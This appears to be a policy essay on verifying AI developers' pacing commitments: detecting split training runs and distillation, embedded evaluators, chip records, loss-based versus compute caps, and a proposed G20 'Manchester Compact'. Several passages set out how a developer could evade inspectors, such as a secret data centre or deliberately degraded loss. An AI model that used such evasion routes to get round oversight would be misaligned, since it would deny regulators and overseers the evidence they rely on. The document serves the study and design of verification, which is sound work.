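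Disclosure is the weakest source of evidence for detecting a split run, because both halves are below the limit and the developer can describe each one truthfully. The agreement could fix this by requiring developers to name the weights each run started from. Inspectors could then compare the fingerprint of those weights with that of the first run's final weights. If the developer of a split run claims the weights came from somewhere else, it is telling a specific lie that inspectors and evaluators can investigate.

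Distillation would be harder to catch. The developer could spend 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a first model and then use its answers to train a second from scratch. The two would share no weights, so comparing fingerprints would not reveal the link. An evaluator might find the plan in a document or learn where the training data came from. Loss could help a little, since a model that predicts text much better than expected from its reported compute warrants questions, though the developer may just have found a good new method.

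Embedded evaluators are more useful than chip monitoring for detecting a skipped review, because logs don't show whether anyone read the results. An evaluator can ask for the analysis and talk to whoever wrote it. Under some of the current terms, though, evaluators might still miss the violation. OpenAI's arrangements, for instance, cover selected models and parts of its work, which might not include the relevant review.

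The rule must also define "previous model" carefully. If it means the last model the company trained, the company could train a small, harmless model after Model A, review that one in an afternoon and start Model B without finishing its review of Model A. The agreement would have to require finished reviews of all earlier models above some size.

Several imperfect checks can be much better than one. If chip records have a 50% chance of exposing a violation, evaluators 40% and insiders 20%, and the three are independent, the chance that at least one exposes it is

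1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 76%

But the checks are not really independent. A developer that trains Model B in a secret data centre with a small, loyal team hides it from the chip inspectors, the evaluators and most of its employees at once, so the true chance of detection could be much lower than 76%. A complete list of chips therefore remains valuable even if evaluators have excellent access inside the company.

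### Verifying promises to slow down

The rule in this example is a pacing commitment because it makes developers wait. Companies say they would accept such commitments if they could check that their rivals were doing the same. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic would slow or pause only if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too, and added that this obviously would not happen.

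OpenAI says it has already paused on its own. On 30 November Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that it had stopped training and evaluating its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The Rupture Brief points out that their essay names no outside verifier. The claim may well be true, but a rival deciding whether to pause too would want better evidence, such as compute records showing how OpenAI used its chips that month.

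Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Nobody would go past the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by developing a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

One difficulty is that developers measure loss differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which makes its loss per token look lower. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 240. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 320, their losses per token are 0.96 and 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.24 for both, so this problem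 is easy to fix, as OpenAI employees quickly replied.

A harder problem is that each company tests its models on its own private code. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's loss record in response to OpenAI's, but the two can't be compared directly. METR has people working with both companies, so it could in principle write a new test text, run both companies' models on it and report the results without showing either company's code to the other. Both companies would have to agree, and METR would have to keep the text out of the training data.

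Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also worries that developers who reached a limit on pretraining could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path", or use the time to find better training methods. He suggests that evaluators working inside companies could provide outside checks. Charnock and colleagues likewise say that embedded evaluators could verify future pacing commitments.

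Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim's post, thinks loss is a poor basis for a limit. A developer could deliberately make its model slightly worse at predicting text while barely affecting the abilities it cares about. Its researchers would also keep improving their methods, so the developer could advance suddenly when the limit ended. Stein-Perlman prefers a cap on compute, followed by a required delay before deployment.

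A compute cap looks easier to verify, because inspectors can count chips and check how a company uses them without agreeing on how to measure intelligence. Unlike a limit on individual models, a cap on all of a company's research computing also limits experiments. But better training methods would gradually weaken the cap, as they weaken the EU's threshold. Governments would have to lower it repeatedly, probably against the wishes of companies that had just bought the chips.

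### The Manchester Compact

Agreements between companies bind only the companies that sign them. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 and wants to use its presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

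"Independent safety checks" could mean anything from a few tests of a finished model to inspectors with permanent access to a company's research. To verify pacing commitments, the checks would have to cover research done before a model's release and provide enough evidence to persuade other governments that nobody was cheating. The G20 has no inspectors and can't force its members to do anything, but it includes the United States and China, so the two governments that matter most would at least be part of the discussion.

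A weak agreement could make matters worse if governments treated it as a reason to postpone their own laws. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation. Britain could instead require independent checks at home first, then offer other countries a system that already works. Illinois has passed an audit law without waiting for a treaty, even though developers might object that acting first would put them at a disadvantage.

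The AI Security Institute raised a more basic problem in a letter to Burnham the day before his announcement. Its leaders said there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current techniques can make more capable systems safe (Faisal 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Independent inspectors might therefore confirm that a company had completed every agreed test without knowing whether its next model was safe to train. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume after a pause, so governments might also struggle to agree when to end a limit.

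Incident reporting would be easier to start with, since California and the EU already require it. But the governments would need a better definition of an incident than California's to get reports of events like the attack on Hugging Face.
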